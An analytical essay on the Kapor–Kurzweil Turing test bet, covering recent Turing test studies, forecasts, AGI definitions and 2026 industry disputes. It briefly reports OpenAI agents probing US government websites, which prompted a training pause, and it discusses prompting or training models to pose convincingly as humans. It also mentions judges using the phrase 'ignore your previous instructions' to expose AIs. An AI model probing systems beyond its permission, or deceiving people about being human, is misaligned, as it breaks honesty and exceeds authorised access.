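| Llama 3.1, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

The persona came from a prompt that told the model to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, concludes in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that the result still depended heavily on tricks. He says ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona, but this is true only of GPT-4o, and the margin was too small to be meaningful.

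Jones and Bergen reply that tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than a real person who was also trying to seem human. They also think it matters little whether the model or the people who wrote its prompt get the credit. This is clearly right for the bet, since the rules allow the computer to use any hardware and software.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, object that a perfect imitation of a person should score 50%, so a higher score suggests a flaw in the experiment. The typical conversation had only about eight messages. Participants earned no bonus for choosing correctly, and they switched between judging and being judged. Nearly a quarter of the judges' verdicts on ELIZA were wrong, which suggests some judges weren't paying much attention.

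Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of the games, but that doesn't make it more human than a person. The judges made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges made strange remarks to see how the other side would react, or told it to ignore its previous instructions. The judges in the bet will have two hours with each candidate and could prepare dozens of such prompts.

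### Longer and stricter tests

Rahimov and colleagues also ran their own experiment with an easy and a harder version of the test. In the easy version, participants chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the harder version, they chatted with a person and an AI for five minutes, and both the tester and the human partner earned an extra 50 cents if the tester identified the AI. An ordinary language model could pass the easy version but not the harder one.

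AI did worse in two other studies than in Jones and Bergen's. When Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, participants identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine in 97% of cases. Restrepo Echavarría's judges identified ChatGPT in nine of ten WhatsApp conversations, which lasted about seven minutes each. Both studies tested models older than GPT-4.5, so the longer conversations may not be the main reason for the difference.

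*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found no significant effect of conversation length on how well participants could tell human group chats from simulated ones. But those participants read finished conversations. Extra time should help a judge more if they can ask follow-up questions, return to an earlier answer and look for contradictions.

At the pace of Jones and Bergen's games, a two-hour interview would contain about 230 messages. If an AI had a 5% chance of giving itself away in each five minutes, it would have a 71% chance of doing so at least once in two hours. An AI could therefore do very well in their experiment and still usually fail the bet's test. It would also struggle to get through two hours with a suspicious judge on replies of fewer than five words.

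No one seems to have published a two-hour test of a current model. *Inverse Turing Bench* (June 2026), which tests how well language models act as the judge, still took its 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

### When will the bet's own test happen?

The rules provide for a final session in 2029. Kurzweil or any committee member can ask for an earlier one but must raise the money for it, and the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, doesn't have to hold more than two before the final. In 2014 the organizers of a British competition announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had passed the Turing test, but Kurzweil did not accept that it had and did not claim victory.

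In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's test before 2030. On a related question, their median date for an AI passing a long test with informed, adversarial judges was 10 May 2029. That is only about eight months before the deadline, so the 85% looks rather high unless they expected the bet's judges to be easier to fool.

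Kurzweil could also lose if no company trains a model to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, argued that nobody will, which "pretty much guarantees" that he loses under the bet's literal terms. This seems too strong, because Jones and Bergen got GPT-4.5 to pose as a teenager with a short prompt, and they mention that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Kurzweil needs only one group with a capable model and some interest in winning to do either.

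One of the two men could also concede without a test. Kapor might do so if he came to believe that AI was intelligent enough to pass and would fail only because its developers had trained it to be honest.

### Broader definitions of human-level AI

Passing the Turing test might not show that AI has reached human level. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes three views of language models: that they have passed and are therefore intelligent, that they have passed without being intelligent, and that they have not passed. Kurzweil has to hold that passing a proper test requires fully human-level intelligence. If an AI won him the bet in 2029 but still couldn't do many ordinary jobs, he would have been wrong about what the test measures, even though he was right about the date.

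His own description of the milestone has also become broader. In 2005, as AI Impacts quotes him, he expected computers to pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s", which he thought would indicate intelligence indistinguishable from a person's. In March 2026, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that he also expects AGI, which it described as a computer that can do everything a person can, including any job, better and faster. That is close to the AI Impacts surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence, which is far more demanding than a conversational test.

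Metaculus's question about the first general AI system requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical work but requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly everything else.

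| Test | What AI must do | Has AI done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute Turing test | Convince judges as often as a real person does | Yes, in 2025, with a persona |
| Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Fool two of three judges in two-hour interviews, and rank level with two of three people | No session held yet, apparently |
| Metaculus's general AI system | Pass a long Turing test, exams and programming problems, and build a model car | Not in a single system, as far as anyone has shown |
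| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Beat top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | No |
| AGI as RIA Novosti describes Kurzweil's forecast | Do any job or task a person can, better and faster | No |

### How close are the newest systems?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has done extremely well on tests that were very hard for earlier models. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an AI learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra scored 99.9% and needed on average about half as many actions per level as people did. For that score, OpenAI used a special harness (the software that connects a model to a task) that its competitors couldn't use. With the benchmark's standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

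The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since they can all use the same harness. The higher score is arguably more relevant to Kurzweil's forecast, because he predicted what machines would be able to do, with whatever software they need. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, doesn't regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI. The puzzles are closed environments in which the same action always has the same effect, unlike most situations people deal with at work.

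Mathematics benchmarks are now almost useless for measuring the best models. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI systems had helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. If the proof holds up, AI has helped to solve a problem that no mathematician had solved alone. The same article says that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and must interpret the results.

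People are also still doing much of the work on ordinary research tasks. OpenAI estimates that its agents still fail at most tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of this length had needed human intervention. Agents with that record do not outperform the best researchers on 90% of their work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to do that and to meet the same standard in every other profession that works mainly with information, including law, accounting and teaching.

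Physical work is further behind. Robots missed the researchers' forecast for folding laundry, and many jobs involve handling objects in places not designed for robots. If Kurzweil's AGI must be able to do any job, the date will probably depend on progress in robotics, which is irrelevant if the AGI only has to talk like a person.

### The dispute of September 2026

Some industry leaders think AGI is already here, or nearly so. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, declared that it had arrived when OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted his claim but was slightly more cautious. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he wrote that "We're now moving into the AGI era", whether people date its start to Astra, the model before it or the next one.

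Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing for Astra, according to a report by The New Stack cited in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

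Marcus replied that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, and called the announcement "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He offered a ten-point definition and judged that Astra met only one or two of the points. He accepts that Astra is much better at some things, such as programming, but Expansión reports that he sees no evidence that this ability extends to all areas.

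Both men's earlier statements help explain the disagreement. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, published earlier in 2026, Brockman put himself at "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to be "jagged", or much better at some tasks than others, but able to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI existed, but he meant an AI agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

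By Huang's definition, AGI could exist while people still did most of the world's difficult work, which has little to do with what Kurzweil forecast. Brockman's definition is closer, and the test results help explain why he thinks Astra is near it. But an AI that needs frequent help with half a day's research still falls short of handling almost any intellectual task, so Marcus has the better case about September 2026. Huang's and Brockman's companies also gain when investors and customers believe that AGI has arrived, though Marcus has spent decades arguing that the field's methods are inadequate.

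Some forecasts of what comes next have the same problem. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Jason Lee (2026) asks how anyone will grade the last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, which is "AGI 2027". Nathan Benaich, the investor who writes the report, grades his predictions every year and is fairly strict. He judged two of the previous ten fully correct, five partly correct and three wrong. But he did not define AGI, so by October 2027 he may be able to choose between several answers.

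### What Kurzweil says now

Kurzweil has not moved his date, even though others now give earlier ones. *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026) reports that he told a conference in San Francisco in April 2026 that the definition of AGI might be vague but that it would certainly arrive by 2029. He is writing a book, planned for 2029, whose title translates as "AGI Has Arrived!". In September, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still stood by his forecast of around 2029.

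"By 2029 at the latest" is a slightly different claim from "in 2029", because it would also be correct if AGI arrived in 2027. The vagueness he admits is a bigger problem for anyone checking the forecast. If AI in 2029 is still much better at some tasks than others, he and his critics will each be able to cite a definition that supports their view. The bet is more useful because he agreed to its rules with an opponent 27 years in advance and can't change them on his own.

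### Could the pauses of 2026 delay the date?

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026 for safety reasons. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, it paused training of its latest models, a decision the Associated Press linked to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It also abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Live Science reports that AI executives have jointly called for research to slow down.

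A two-week pause at one company makes almost no difference to a forecast three years ahead, especially if its competitors carry on. A long pause across the whole industry would matter a lot. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, for example, a year without progress would mean three fewer doublings. If Metaculus's median date for the first pass of a long, adversarial Turing test is right, an industry-wide delay of eight months would push that pass beyond the end of 2029.

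How much a pause matters also depends on the test. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires a commercially available AI, so a very capable system that a company keeps private wouldn't count. Kurzweil could still enter an unreleased model in his bet. He may not need a much more powerful model, because existing ones may mostly need practice at staying in character for a two-hour conversation, which developers can add without a huge new training run.

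Pauses in AI development are a greater threat to Kurzweil's prediction that AI will match people at everything, which probably requires more capable models. He made no exception for a deliberate slowdown, so if governments or companies hold AI back and it reaches that level in 2032, his date will have been wrong, even if developers could have met it.
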